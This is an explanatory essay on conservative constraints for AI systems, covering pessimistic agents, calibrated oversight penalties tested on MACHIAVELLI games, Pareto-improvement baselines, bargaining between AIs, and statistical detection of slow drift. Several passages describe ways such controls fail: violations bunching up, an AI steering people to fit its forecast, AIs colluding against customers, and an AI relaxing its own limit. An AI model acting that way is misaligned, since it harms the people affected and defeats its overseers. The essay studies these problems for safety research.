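Researchers are still looking for guarantees that require fewer assumptions. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses data from a safe policy to decide how far an untested policy may depart from it, at a level of risk the user sets in advance. The user need not know what kind of model fits the problem, and the guarantee holds for a finite amount of data. The researchers tested the method on tasks including question answering and the design of biological molecules.

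All these guarantees concern average performance, so a new policy may serve most households better and a few much worse, as long as the average does not fall.

### Assuming the worst

Counting how often the AI has seen each state works only if states repeat, and in a complex environment an AI may never see exactly the same situation twice. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent for such environments. The agent considers many possible models of the world and updates their probabilities as it observes more. It then selects the most probable models, adding them in order until their combined probability exceeds β, and chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those models.

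Suppose the aquifer AI has three models, with probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03. A new pumping schedule would earn 12 in the first two, but in the third it would ruin the wells and earn nothing. The engineer's schedule earns 10 in all three. With β at 0.95, the AI considers only the first two models and adopts the new schedule. With β at 0.98, it must also consider the third, so it keeps the engineer's schedule.

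An agent this cautious might never discover anything, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, such as a person or a policy known to be safe. The agent lets the mentor decide when it seems likely enough that the mentor would earn much more reward. They prove that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's, and that the probability of the agent asking for help falls to zero.

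The main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For any such event, such as the collapse of the aquifer, one of the agent's models matches the real world exactly until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. No observation before the event can count against this model, because until then it makes the same predictions as the true model. If β is high enough, the model stays in the set, so the worst case for any action that causes the event is zero. The agent will then choose something else or ask the mentor. The probability that it is ever the first to cause the event is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the agent's initial probability for this model. Nobody has to define the event or even think of it in advance. But the mentor must be trustworthy, since the theorem does not rule out the mentor causing the event.

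This protection requires the agent to plan for extremely improbable worlds. If w is one in a million and the council wants 99 percent confidence, 1 − β can be at most one in a hundred million. The theorem also applies equally to good and bad events. With the same β, the agent is just as unlikely to be the first to build a new waterworks if the model in which the waterworks ends all reward also starts with a probability of one in a million. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with high probability, such unprecedented changes are useless to the agent by its own pessimistic estimate.

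They argue informally that the agent could still do better than a human mentor, because people often overlook patterns that are 99 percent certain to be real. In their toy example, a mentor chooses between rewards of 1 and ½ by flipping a fair coin, and the agent learns to take the larger reward more than half the time. Nobody knows whether it would do much better than people in complex environments. The full agent can't be run, because its calculations are intractable except with very simple sets of models. The results about matching the mentor hold only in the limit, with no bound on how long the agent takes to catch up.

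### Adjusting the penalty after each mistake

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, by William Overman and Mohsen Bayati, presents a method that works with current language models. They call it Calibrated Collective Oversight. At each step, the AI has several possible actions, including a cautious default such as doing nothing or asking a person. The AI scores each action for usefulness. Several overseers, which can be weaker models, score the same actions on matters such as honesty or harm. The penalty for an action is the sum, over all overseers, of the difference between their score for that action and their score for the default. As in attainable utility preservation, gains count as well as losses. The AI picks the action with the highest value of

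usefulness − λ × penalty

The designer sets a target rate of violations instead of choosing λ. After each action, the system records a loss between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

new λ = old λ + η × (loss − target)

where η sets the size of the adjustment. With η at 0.1 and a target of 5 percent, a full violation raises λ by 0.095 and a safe action lowers it by 0.005. One violation therefore cancels nineteen safe actions, and λ stays level when one action in twenty is a violation.

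The proof uses another telescoping sum. Adding up the changes in λ shows that the average loss over n actions equals the target plus (final λ − initial λ)/(ηn). λ cannot rise much above a certain ceiling, because above it the penalty outweighs any gain in usefulness and the AI always takes the default, which Overman and Bayati assume is harmless. If the ceiling is 1 and λ starts at 0, the average loss is at most the target plus 11/n. This holds for any sequence of situations, even one that an adversary chooses, but only if the overseers, taken together, score every other action differently from the default. If they score a harmful action almost the same as the default, the ceiling is very high and the AI may commit many violations before λ reaches it.

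They tested the method on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based adventure games in which players can gain by lying, stealing or killing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the actions, and five overseers based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them. They used two games, *Hero of Kendrickstone* and *Pendragon Rising*, with ten runs of 100 steps for each setting.

| Setting | Kendrickstone: violations | Kendrickstone: reward | Pendragon: violations | Pendragon: reward |
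|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the default | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |
| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |

The violation rates were close to their targets. They were slightly too high at the 5 percent target, probably because 100 steps are too few for the 11/n term to become small. In *Kendrickstone*, the AI could cut its violations substantially without losing reward. In *Pendragon*, it lost about a fifth of its reward even at the loosest target. A test on coding tasks also gave violation rates close to the targets.

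The games have no action for doing nothing, so the researchers defined the default as the action with the fewest violations. The loss counted only violations beyond that minimum, which made the default harmless by definition. The games are thus a good test of whether λ settles at the right level, but the system already had a model that could count the violations in every available action. Outside a game, a designer may have no such model and no default known to be safe.

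### What a violation rate allows

The guarantee on violations and the cumulative constraint on reward both limit a rate, so the total violations and the total shortfall in reward they permit grow for as long as the AI keeps running. An AI with a violation rate of 5 percent commits about 500 violations in 10,000 actions, and the guarantee with the numbers above allows up to 511. An AI that may fall 10 percent behind an engineer who earns a reward of 10 a day can be 3,650 behind after ten years.

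The violations may also come all at once. In the basic version of the method, λ keeps falling while the AI behaves well, much as a learner builds up slack by copying the trusted option. After 1,000 safe actions, λ could be at −5, and the formula would then reward the AI for departing from the default. The AI could commit 64 violations in a row before λ reached the ceiling, for an overall rate of only 6 percent. The designer can prevent this by keeping λ at or above zero, and the guarantee still holds.

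Even so, the target works partly as an allowance for harm. Overman and Bayati compared their adjustable penalty with a fixed one in a gridworld where animals are common in summer and scarce in winter. In a 70-step summer run, the harm score was 61 with the adjustable penalty, compared with 88 with the fixed one. In winter it was 55 compared with 19, because the AI became less cautious and explored more. They consider this the correct trade-off, since there were fewer animals in each place to harm. But total harm across the two runs was slightly higher with the adjustable penalty, at 116 compared with 107.

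The rate doesn't distinguish violations that people can reverse from those they can't. In the MACHIAVELLI tests, killing and trespassing each counted as one violation. A designer could assign a loss of 1 to a killing and 0.01 to a trespass, but the guarantee would still permit about 500 killings in 10,000 actions if the AI did nothing else wrong.

Lowering the target doesn't solve this either. At a target of 0.01 percent, the rate allows one violation in 10,000 actions, but the 11/n term allows another eleven while λ is rising. The designer can avoid most of these by starting λ at the ceiling, where the AI always takes the default. But each safe action then lowers λ by only 0.00001, so after 10,000 safe actions λ has fallen from 1 to 0.9, and the AI has probably taken the default almost every time. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that their method is not well suited to very rare catastrophes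 and recommend monitoring individual actions as well.

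## Making no one worse off

A rule about average performance allows an AI to help most people at the expense of a few. The Pareto test, which takes its name from the economist Vilfredo Pareto, does not, since a Pareto improvement must not leave anyone worse off. The measure is a separate welfare score Xᵢ for each person i, and the constraint is

Xᵢ(result) ≥ Xᵢ(baseline) for every i

with a strict gain for at least one person. One person's gain cannot cancel another's loss, so nobody has to decide how much a unit of one person's welfare is worth in units of someone else's.

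Few real reforms are Pareto improvements, because nearly all of them leave somebody worse off. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a looser test, which a change passes if the winners gain enough to compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do compensate them. Suppose the aquifer AI moves water from a farm to a bottling plant. The plant gains $100,000 a year and the farmer loses $60,000. If the plant pays the farmer $70,000, both are better off and the change is a Pareto improvement. If it pays nothing, the change still passes the Kaldor–Hicks test, even though the farmer may go bankrupt.

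The looser test can also approve both a change and its reversal, as the economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941. Suppose plan P leaves two households with welfare levels of (5, 1), which transfers between them could turn into (2, 4). Plan Q leaves them with (1, 3), which transfers could turn into (6, 2). Switching from P to Q passes the test, because (6, 2) is better for both households than (5, 1). Switching back also passes, because (2, 4) is better for both than (1, 3). If nobody makes the transfers, an AI using this test could keep switching between the two plans forever.

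### Two baselines, two verdicts

The Pareto test avoids comparing people with one another, but it still needs a baseline. Suppose three people each have a welfare of 10 today. Without the AI, shifts in the local economy would soon change their welfare to (8, 12, 10). The AI can choose between two policies.

| Policy | Result | Compared with today (10, 10, 10) | Compared with no AI (8, 12, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
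| A | (9, 13, 11) | First person loses 1 | Everyone gains 1 |
| B | (10, 11, 10) | Second person gains 1, nobody loses | Second person loses 1 |

Policy A is a Pareto improvement over the forecast but not over the present, and policy B is a Pareto improvement over the present but not over the forecast. The three people also have reasons to disagree about which baseline the AI should use. The present protects the first person better because she is about to become worse off, while the forecast protects the second better because he is about to gain.

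The council could require the AI to satisfy both tests. Everyone must then get at least the higher of their two figures, which is (10, 12, 10). These add up to 32, while the present and the forecast each add up to 30, so a policy must create at least two new units of welfare to pass. Policy A creates three. If people can transfer welfare as they transfer money, the second person can give one unit to the first, and the result of (10, 12, 11) passes both tests. But the transfer must actually happen, which the Kaldor–Hicks test does not require.

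### A thousand times as much

The engineer Eric Drexler takes the present as his baseline. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk to the effective altruism community, Drexler (2018) argued that AI could increase world output so much that fighting over shares would no longer make sense.

In his model, two parties each hold half of everything. He measures the value of wealth by its logarithm, so each doubling is worth the same. If total resources grow by 50 percent and one party takes 90 percent of the new total, the other falls from 0.5 units to 0.15. If resources grow a thousandfold, the other party rises to 100 units even with the same split.

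| Growth | Gain in log wealth from an equal split | Gain from taking 90 percent | Highest risk of failure at which the grab pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.41 | 0.99 | 59 percent |
| Thousandfold | 6.91 | 7.50 | 8 percent |

The last column assumes that a party whose grab fails is left with what it had at the start. With modest growth, a grab that is more likely to fail than to succeed can still be a good bet. With thousandfold growth, it is a bad bet unless success is almost certain, because a party that fails misses out on an enormous gain. A war that also destroyed what the party already had would make the bet worse.

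Taking 90 percent instead of half adds 0.59 in both rows, so the logarithm alone does not make greed less attractive. Drexler acknowledges this in a note to his later essay, also called *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, and adds the psychological claim that most people would work much harder to double their present income than to double a windfall that had already changed their lives. The table suggests that his argument depends on this claim less than he thinks, as long as a grab carries a real risk of failure.

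He calls the resulting futures "Paretotopian", which the essay defines as outcomes where "(almost) everyone is better off, and (almost) no one is worse off" than now. These futures can still be unequal. In the talk, Drexler imagined a world in which billionaires build starships while the global poor "only have orbital spacecraft". He admits that growth does less for people who want high rank, and that the desire for power over others remains a problem. He also sets aside the upheaval that such rapid change would bring, which could leave some people worse off however much they owned.

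Drexler describes a goal for governments, which he hopes will reach agreements before the growth begins. He does not propose the Pareto test as a constraint on an AI.

### Compared with no superintelligence

The researcher David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposed something closer to such a constraint in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022). He sketched a system in which AI services help people build a scientific model of the world and state what they want in the model's terms. A program then calculates how much each stakeholder would gain from each possible policy and selects a bargain. The stakeholders compare that bargain with where the world was already heading and vote on whether to go ahead.

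His 2023 post *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them* contains the ethical requirement that anyone who intends to use powerful AI to end the current period of danger should propose plans "as close as possible to fair Pareto improvements for all citizens". He wants to judge the plans by both each citizen's own values and an impersonal standard of well-being. To choose among them, he suggests the Nash bargaining solution, which picks the outcome with the largest product of everyone's gains over a fallback. His fallback is a lottery in which a randomly chosen citizen decides everything.

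Thomas Cederborg, an independent critic of such proposals, objected that this lottery rewards cruelty. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had planned to use the same lottery in his own proposal, accepted the objection in a 2023 note in Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*. He imagines that 1 percent of people sincerely want to create hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If heaven is worth 1 and getting nothing is worth 0, the lottery is worth at most 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to an ordinary person. Ordinary people would therefore rather get nothing than face the lottery, so the 1 percent can demand the whole future in return for not tormenting anyone.

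In the discussion below his list, davidad replied that the citizen drawn by lot would choose only among Pareto improvements, with "no superintelligence" as the baseline. This rules out the hell, because its victims would be worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

The comparison still needs a forecast of how billions of people would live without the AI. davidad noticed that a related penalty, on departures from the status quo, might lead an AI to seize control of people's surroundings to make the forecast come true. Other baselines encourage the same interference. He hopes to prevent this by giving the AI a model that deliberately leaves human behavior uncertain. But that uncertainty also makes the Pareto test harder to apply. If the second person in the table might have reached either 12 or 14 without the AI, nobody can tell whether policy A's 13 leaves him better or worse off.

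### One person's veto

Cederborg then attacked the Pareto requirement itself. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets* (2025) concludes that, for a large group of people, nothing a powerful AI could do would be a Pareto improvement. His argument, which he gave in more detail in online discussions, is as follows.

1. The baseline is a world without a powerful AI.
2. Bob believes that a powerful AI has a duty to punish heretics. He would rather have no AI than one that neglects this duty, no matter what else it gives him.
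3. Bob considers Dave a heretic, and Dave would rather have no AI than be punished by one.
4. An AI that punishes Dave leaves him worse off than the baseline. An AI that spares him leaves Bob worse off.
5. So no powerful AI is a Pareto improvement.

A commenter asked why Bob should mind if heretics go unpunished once an AI is in charge, since they also go unpunished in the baseline. Cederborg answered that Bob objects to having a wicked ruler, and that Bob considers an AI wicked if it spares the wicked. Many people feel this way about officials who fail in a serious duty, though few would keep objecting regardless of the consequences.

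The argument depends on whether a person who bears others ill will can be compensated when they benefit. The same commenter described nine heretics and a fanatic who have twenty cakes to share. The fanatic values each cake he gets at 1 and loses 1 for each cake that a heretic gets. If he takes eleven and the heretics get one each, he gains 11 − 9 = 2 and each heretic gains 1, so everyone is better off despite the ill will. Cederborg's Bob would not accept any number of cakes as compensation. For the argument to hold in a population of billions, there need only be one person like him and one person he wants punished.

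Moving the baseline does not clearly help. The commenter suggested comparing each plan with a world in which the AI exists but does nothing, so that Bob's objection to its existence would no longer count against any plan. Cederborg replied that someone else might not regard a wholly passive AI as a ruler. That person would see it as a wicked ruler once it acted, so every action would again be worse than the baseline for them.

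If no plan passes, an AI that obeys the rule does nothing. That failure is fairly safe, and perhaps tolerable, as long as nobody else builds an AI without the rule. If a rival is about to build one, the designers would be comparing their plans with a world without superintelligence, which is no longer an option.

### What the replies give up

One reply is to count what people would want after reflection instead of what they want now. Under Yudkowsky's proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, the AI would work out what people would want if they knew what it knew, could consider all the arguments, and understood themselves better. Bob might then stop wanting to punish anyone. But the argument still holds if even one such person keeps his view, and better information does not obviously change what somebody values. The guarantee also changes, because Bob would be no worse off by the standards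 of a person he might have become, rather than by his own. If the designers adjust the method of reflection until Bob's objection disappears, which Cederborg warns against, they are no longer finding out what he wants.

Another reply is to ignore some preferences about other people. Cederborg himself favors this, and gave a version in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (2023). The AI would count a preference about Steve only if it shows concern for Steve's well-being or if Steve would approve of the AI counting it. Bob would then have no say over Dave's punishment. Economists do something similar when they call a tax reform a Pareto improvement without checking whether it upsets people who want their neighbors to suffer.

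This gives up the claim that everyone is at least as well off by their own standards. It also requires someone to sort the preferences, which can be hard. Bob may sincerely believe that punishment will save Dave's soul, which sounds like concern for Dave's well-being. The rule can also miss changes that everybody wants. In an example Amartya Sen gave in 1970, a prude and a libertine have one copy of a scandalous book. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each has a say only over his own reading, the libertine reads the book, although both would prefer that the prude did. Cederborg's rule can avoid this outcome if the prude approves of the AI counting the libertine's wish, but the AI then has to find out what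 each person would approve of.

Ignoring every preference about people does not help either. Cederborg imagines two men, Intef and Ahmose, who each think that a powerful AI must restore an ancient Egyptian temple, but they want different temples that need the same stones. Neither man wishes anyone harm. If each would rather have no AI than one that builds the wrong temple, every plan would leave at least one of them worse off. To avoid this, the designers would also have to ignore people's views about how the AI itself should behave, which most people would expect to count.

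Drexler's "almost everyone" removes the veto more simply, and davidad's wording, "as close as possible", allows similar exceptions. The vote in his 2022 design could also be a weighted majority, so no single stakeholder could block a plan. But these changes remove the protection for each individual, which was the test's main attraction. The same exception that lets the AI overrule Bob also lets it overrule Dave. Cederborg points out that choosing whom to count can also be dangerous. Suppose the AI counts only Bob and an altruist who wants people's lives to go well on average. Bob will agree to a plan only if it punishes heretics, and the altruist will agree if everyone else gains enough to raise the average. The plans that pass would then make heretics' lives much worse.

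Cederborg's argument works for a measure that includes everything people care about, but much less well for a narrower one. If Xᵢ is a person's health, income and freedom, an AI that spares Dave takes nothing from Bob. davidad suggested a minimum like this, where everyone keeps the resources for at least their previous standard of living. We can't claim that everyone would consent to an AI that follows such a rule, but it still seems the better constraint because it protects Dave without requiring Bob's permission.

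### Bargaining as before, with a cheaper war

Powerful AI systems may also have to bargain with one another. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that works on preventing conflict between such systems, recommends a version of the Pareto test whose baseline is how the parties would have bargained anyway. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced the idea in 2022 as a "safe Pareto improvement". Let p be the strategies the parties would otherwise use, and f a change to those strategies. Then f is a safe Pareto improvement if every party does at least as well under f(p) as under p, for every p they might have used.

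The agenda gives the example of two AIs that both want to shape the values of their successor. One demands half of the influence, and the other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. The demands add up to 130 percent, so everyone loses. The safe improvement keeps both demands, but after a refusal each AI tries to take over without using a doomsday device. Suppose each side loses 100 points in a doomsday and 10 in a fight, and that AI 1 might demand 20 or 50 points while AI 2 might demand 50 or 80.

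| AI 1 demands | AI 2 demands | Original result | Result after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | (20, 50) | (20, 50) |
| 20 | 80 | (20, 80) | (20, 80) |
| 50 | 50 | (50, 50) | (50, 50) |
| 50 | 80 | (−100, −100) | (−10, −10) |

Neither AI does worse in any row, so both can accept the change without knowing which row they are in. An agreement to split the points equally would not be safe in this sense. It would be far better for both than doomsday, but AI 2 would lose 30 points in the second row. Accepting the change also doesn't require the AIs to agree on what would be fair, which is often the hardest part of a bargain.

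As a refinement, both sides can simulate the fight and honor the result, as armies have sometimes let two champions settle a battle. An AI can also give its successor a surrogate goal, something harmless that the successor cares about slightly more than the original goal. A blackmailer then has a reason to threaten the surrogate instead, and if it carries out the threat, the first AI loses nothing it originally cared about.

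The comparison holds only if the demands stay the same, but making conflict less damaging gives an AI a reason to demand more. Suppose AI 2 thinks there is a 75 percent chance that AI 1 will demand only 20. With the doomsday device, demanding 80 is worth 0.75 × 80 − 0.25 × 100 = 35 on average, so AI 2 settles for a guaranteed 50. Without the device, demanding 80 is worth 0.75 × 80 − 0.25 × 10 = 57.5, so AI 2 demands 80. If AI 2's estimate is right, AI 1's average result drops from 27.5 to 12.5, so AI 1 would have been better off refusing the change.

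The agenda therefore considers conditions on how the parties choose their demands. Under participation independence, an AI demands what it would have demanded if the other side had refused to take part. Foreknowledge independence is stricter and requires the AI to demand what it would have if it had known about that refusal from the start. Suppose an AI demands 60 percent whether or not the other side takes part, but would have demanded 50 percent if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. It satisfies only the first condition. Researchers haven't settled which of the two is necessary. Both require the parties to know how an AI would have bargained in a situation that never arose, which is as difficult here as in the definitions of harm.

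The parties may also disagree about which safe improvement to adopt, which brings back the bargaining problem in another form. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, 2024 work by Anthony DiGiovanni and colleagues gives conditions under which each party prefers to take part in the same safe improvement. That improvement leaves nobody worse off than if they had given in completely. In the fourth row, AI 1 would get at least 20 and AI 2 at least 50. But the result assumes that each AI can check exactly how the other's commitments would have responded to different commitments, and that neither expects the other to bargain harder against an AI that takes part.

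The group worries that early decisions could rule out such arrangements. For example, a developer might sensibly forbid an AI to change its values without human approval, but the AI then couldn't adopt a surrogate goal if nobody was available to approve it. The group plans to test whether current models recommend such commitments. In its experience, models mostly reason poorly about the subject, even when given a lot of background material.

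"Everyone" in this definition means only the parties to the bargain. If two AIs divide a market between themselves instead of competing for it, both may gain while their customers lose, and the arrangement would still count as a safe Pareto improvement.

### Which step comes first

Suppose the town has an upper district with 90 units of water and a lower district with 10. A new well adds 20 units. Sharing all the water equally would give each district 60, but this fails the Pareto test because the upper district would lose 30 units. The test rules out any loss from what people have at the start, however they came to have it.

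A rule against making anyone worse off does not settle who gets the new water. If the AI first pipes it to the upper district, the levels become 110 for the upper district and 10 for the lower. If the council then compares each change with the state just before it, the AI can't move any of that water to the lower district, because the upper district would lose. If the AI had sent the new water to the lower district first, the levels would be 90 and 30, and it could not move the water the other way. In both cases neither district can then do better without the other doing worse, so whoever decides which pipe the AI proposes first also decides the final result.

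The council could keep comparing every change with the original (90, 10). The AI could then move from (110, 10) to (90, 30) at any time, so the order would no longer matter. But it could also move back, so neither district could rely on the new water. The original inequality would remain in any case.

*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* warns that a series of small decisions is not the same as a single decision about a transformed world, and growth makes the difference larger. Seventeen rounds of 50 percent growth multiply resources by about 985, close to Drexler's thousandfold. If two equal parties see the whole increase in advance, a grab is worthwhile only when it is very likely to succeed. If they consider one round at a time, the first row of his model applies in every round, and a grab with a 59 percent risk of failure can still look worthwhile.

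A grab of that kind fails the Pareto test because it leaves the other party with less than before, but taking all of the growth passes. Suppose the upper district starts with 90 units and the lower district with 10, and the upper district takes the entire increase in each of the seventeen rounds. Every round is a Pareto improvement. By the end, the upper district has about 98,500 units and the lower district still has 10, so the lower district's share of the total has fallen from 10 percent to about 0.01 percent.

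## Slow drift that no single action reveals

The lower district in that example never lost any water, but a rule that permits small losses can let them add up to a large one. Nearly every workable rule has such a tolerance. Suppose the council lets its AI lower the aquifer by up to 0.1 percent per step, because the gauge can't reliably measure smaller changes. If the AI uses the full allowance every time, 0.999ⁿ of the water remains after n steps. After 1,000 steps, which take about six weeks at one step an hour, the town has lost 63 percent of its water and the AI has never broken the rule.

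A tighter tolerance only delays the loss. To keep the total loss to 5 percent over 1,000 steps, the council would have to set the limit at about 0.005 percent per step, and over a million steps at about 0.000005 percent. No fixed tolerance above zero protects the town from an AI that runs indefinitely. The council could instead shrink the tolerance each year, allowing 2.5 percent in the first year, 1.25 percent in the second and so on, so that the losses never add up to more than 5 percent. By the tenth year, though, the AI would be allowed a loss of only about 0.005 percent.

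Zero tolerance stops the compounding but forbids almost everything, since even filling one bucket lowers the level. The rule becomes more restrictive as the council adds measures. If an act slightly changes twenty of them, and each is as likely to rise as to fall, the chance that none falls is about one in a million. If the readings are noisy, even an act with no effect will seem to lower X about half the time.

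### The self-torturer and the harmless torturers

Philosophers have argued about this structure for decades, mostly through two thought experiments. In the first, by Warren Quinn, a man wears a device that passes an electric current through his body, with settings from 0 to 1,000. He can't feel the difference between neighboring settings, but 1,000 is agony. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), he may compare all the settings once a week, then he either stays where he is or moves up one. Each move up pays $10,000, and he can never permanently return to a lower setting.

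At every setting he prefers to move up, because he gains $10,000 and feels no different. Yet he would rather be at 0 with nothing than at 1,000 with $10 million. His preferences form a loop, and if he follows them one step at a time he ends in a condition he finds unacceptable. He has the information to avoid this, since each week he can compare his present setting with 0 and feel how much has changed, but he goes wrong by basing his decision on the comparison between neighboring settings.

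Derek Parfit's harmless torturers, from his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, spread the steps over many people. Each torturer presses a button that raises the current by an amount no victim can feel, and together they cause terrible pain. Spiekermann (2014), in *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects*, reduces the case to a single victim and sets out four claims that are each plausible:

1. Only an act's own consequences, with everybody else's acts held fixed, can make it wrong.
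2. An act is wrong only if its consequences include harm, or expected harm, that somebody experiences.
3. No single press changes what the victim experiences, although all the presses together cause agony.
4. Every press is wrong.

The third claim implies that no press causes any experienced harm. The first two then imply that no press is wrong, which contradicts the fourth. Spiekermann argues that the third claim is possible, though it may seem to require a thousand zeros to add up to more than zero, because "feels the same as" doesn't carry over from step to step. One patch of color can look the same as a second, and the second the same as a third, while the first and third look different.

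### Three ways out

One answer is to give up the first claim and judge the series or group of acts as a whole. Parfit proposed in 1984 that an act which hurts nobody by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a group of acts that together cause harm. This fits most people's reaction to the torturers, but critics asked why belonging to a harmful set should make a harmless act impermissible. Spiekermann reports that Bart Gruzalski and Michael Otsuka found a further difficulty. Parfit has to say which set of acts would do the least harm, and he can't if adding or removing one act never makes a difference.

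In his unpublished draft *What We Together Do* (1988), Parfit changed his mind and argued that we never need to appeal to what groups do. Suppose that on the torturers' day off, one of them invites his innocent nephew to press a button, which raises the current exactly as it would on a working day. Many people think the nephew does nothing wrong, but then they can't blame a torturer for the effects of his own press either. Parfit thought the nephew did act wrongly, because if the machines are already half primed, it can't matter whether other torturers or a bolt of lightning primed them. He concluded that pain can get worse without anyone noticing, and that each press is wrong because of the small amount it adds.

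Vance (2025) nevertheless defends the appeal to groups. He points out that Parfit still found it useful in the 1988 draft, where Parfit writes that someone whose pollution has an imperceptible effect may need to remind himself that he belongs to a group that does great harm.

Parfit's later view is a version of the second answer, that an imperceptible effect can still be harmful. Kagan (2011) discusses cases in which no one person's action seems to make a difference, and argues that at least one step must make a difference. If the victim says he is not in pain at level 0 and says he is at level 1,000, his answer must change between one level and the next. Spiekermann accepts that the answer changes but does not accept that the feeling does. On his view, the victim can truthfully say both that a level feels just like the last one and that it now hurts.

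Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, avoids this dispute with a lottery. Suppose a fair draw among a thousand tickets, numbered 0 to 999, sets the power level. Somebody then raises the number on every ticket by one, so that they run from 1 to 1,000. If no level is worse than the one below it, the victim is no worse off whichever ticket is drawn, and the change seems permissible. But each level from 1 to 999 is equally likely in both lotteries. The only difference is that the change replaces a one-in-a-thousand chance of feeling nothing with an equal chance of agony, which is clearly worse for the victim. So it can't be true both that no single step makes things worse and that an act is permissible whenever it is guaranteed to make nobody worse off.

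Elga's argument doesn't show which step is harmful, and he sets aside the separate worry that one person's chance of making a difference is too small to matter. The argument still applies when an overseer approves an AI's behavior in bulk. The policy "raise the current by one, whatever it is now" looks harmless at each level from 0 to 999, but an overseer who approves it for every level accepts the worse lottery.

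The third answer is that the self-torturer should choose a setting in advance and stop there. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks a rational person generally sticks to a plan unless there is something wrong with it, and avoids revising it in ways he will later regret. The self-torturer would regret a long run of revisions. One objection is that any setting is arbitrary. If he chose 300, one more step would still earn him $10,000 and feel no different.

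Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman doubt that the self-torturer needs a plan. They compare him with someone surfing the web instead of finishing a memo. One more second never prevents her from finishing, so there is no particular second at which she must stop. She only has to stop early enough to finish, and she may stop at many points even though continuing would be slightly better at each. Portmore, in *What's a rational self-torturer to do?*, likewise grants that every advance satisfies the self-torturer's preferences better than staying put, but denies that he should therefore always advance.

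An arbitrary limit is less of a problem for a designer than for the self-torturer, because a designer can build the limit in and doesn't have to rely on the AI's resolve. But the puzzle returns if the AI can revise its own limit, or if the council agrees to relax it slightly every year.

When X is a number, such as a water level, simple arithmetic shows that Spiekermann's third claim fails. If the level falls 10 units over 1,000 steps, it falls an average of 0.01 units per step, whether or not anybody can see it. The remaining problem is how to measure such small changes.

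### How many actions it takes to see a loss

Suppose the gauge has random errors with a standard deviation of 1 unit, and each of the AI's actions lowers the water by 0.01 units. An inspector measures the effect of each action separately, with that error each time. She wants a test that gives a false alarm only 5 percent of the time if the actions are harmless, and detects the loss 80 percent of the time if it is real. Averaging n measurements reduces the error to 1/√n. For the first requirement, she must sound the alarm only when the average is at least 1.645 of these smaller errors below zero. For the second, the true loss must be another 0.842 of them beyond that line. She therefore needs

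n = ((1.645 + 0.842) / 0.01)² ≈ 62,000

separately measured actions. If the losses accumulate, an aquifer of 100 units is empty after 10,000.

She does much better by reading the level. After n actions the water has fallen by 0.01n units, but the error in a single reading is still 1 unit. The fall reaches the required 2.487 units after about 250 actions, when the town has lost only 2.5 percent of its water. If she reads the gauge after every action and gives later readings more weight, she needs only 57 actions.

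This improvement holds only if the water doesn't refill between actions and the errors are independent and don't grow. She must also test only once, at a time fixed in advance, because repeating a 5 percent test after each of 250 actions would almost certainly give a false alarm.

Above all, she must know what the level would have been without the AI. If she doesn't know the starting value but knows that the undisturbed level would have stayed constant, she can fit a line to the readings, and about 91 are enough. But if rain and other users shift the undisturbed level by about 1 unit at each step, and each shift persists, the noise accumulates along with the losses and she again needs about 62,000 actions. And if the water would have fallen anyway at an unknown steady rate, she can't determine the AI's share from this aquifer alone, however many readings she takes.

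Armstrong and Levinstein suggested using detectability to define low impact. If nobody today can tell whether a particular person lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had very little effect on the world. They would ask how much data about the world, perhaps fifty years on, an ideal observer would need to tell whether anyone had switched the AI on. The less data it would need, the larger the AI's impact. This test covers the AI's whole existence, so an AI can fail it even if each of its actions would pass.

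### A running sum of bad readings

The CUSUM (cumulative sum) test lets an inspector check after every reading without raising many false alarms. The statistician E. S. Page published it in 1954 for monitoring production. *CUSUM Control Charts*, a guide from the statistical software maker JMP, recommends it for detecting small shifts, including gradual drift.

Let z be a reading expressed in standard deviations above or below the expected level. To watch for falls, the inspector keeps a sum S that starts at zero. JMP's *Statistical Details for V-Mask CUSUM Control Charts* gives the update after each reading as

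new S = max(0, old S − (z + k))

and the alarm sounds when S exceeds a limit h. The inspector usually sets k to half the shift she wants to detect. Readings less than k below the expected level reduce the sum, and lower ones add to it. With k at 0.5, four readings of −1.2, −0.3, −0.9 and −1.6 take S to 0.7, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.0. None of the four is remarkable alone, but the sum is rising. The maximum prevents a long run of good readings from building up credit that would hide a later fall.

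With k at 0.5 and h at 5, a chart that watches for both rises and falls gives a false alarm about once in 465 readings, according to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter. A chart that watches only for falls gives false alarms about half as often. If this second chart is applied to the level of the aquifer, and noise is ignored, its sum starts to grow after 50 actions and passes 5 after 82.

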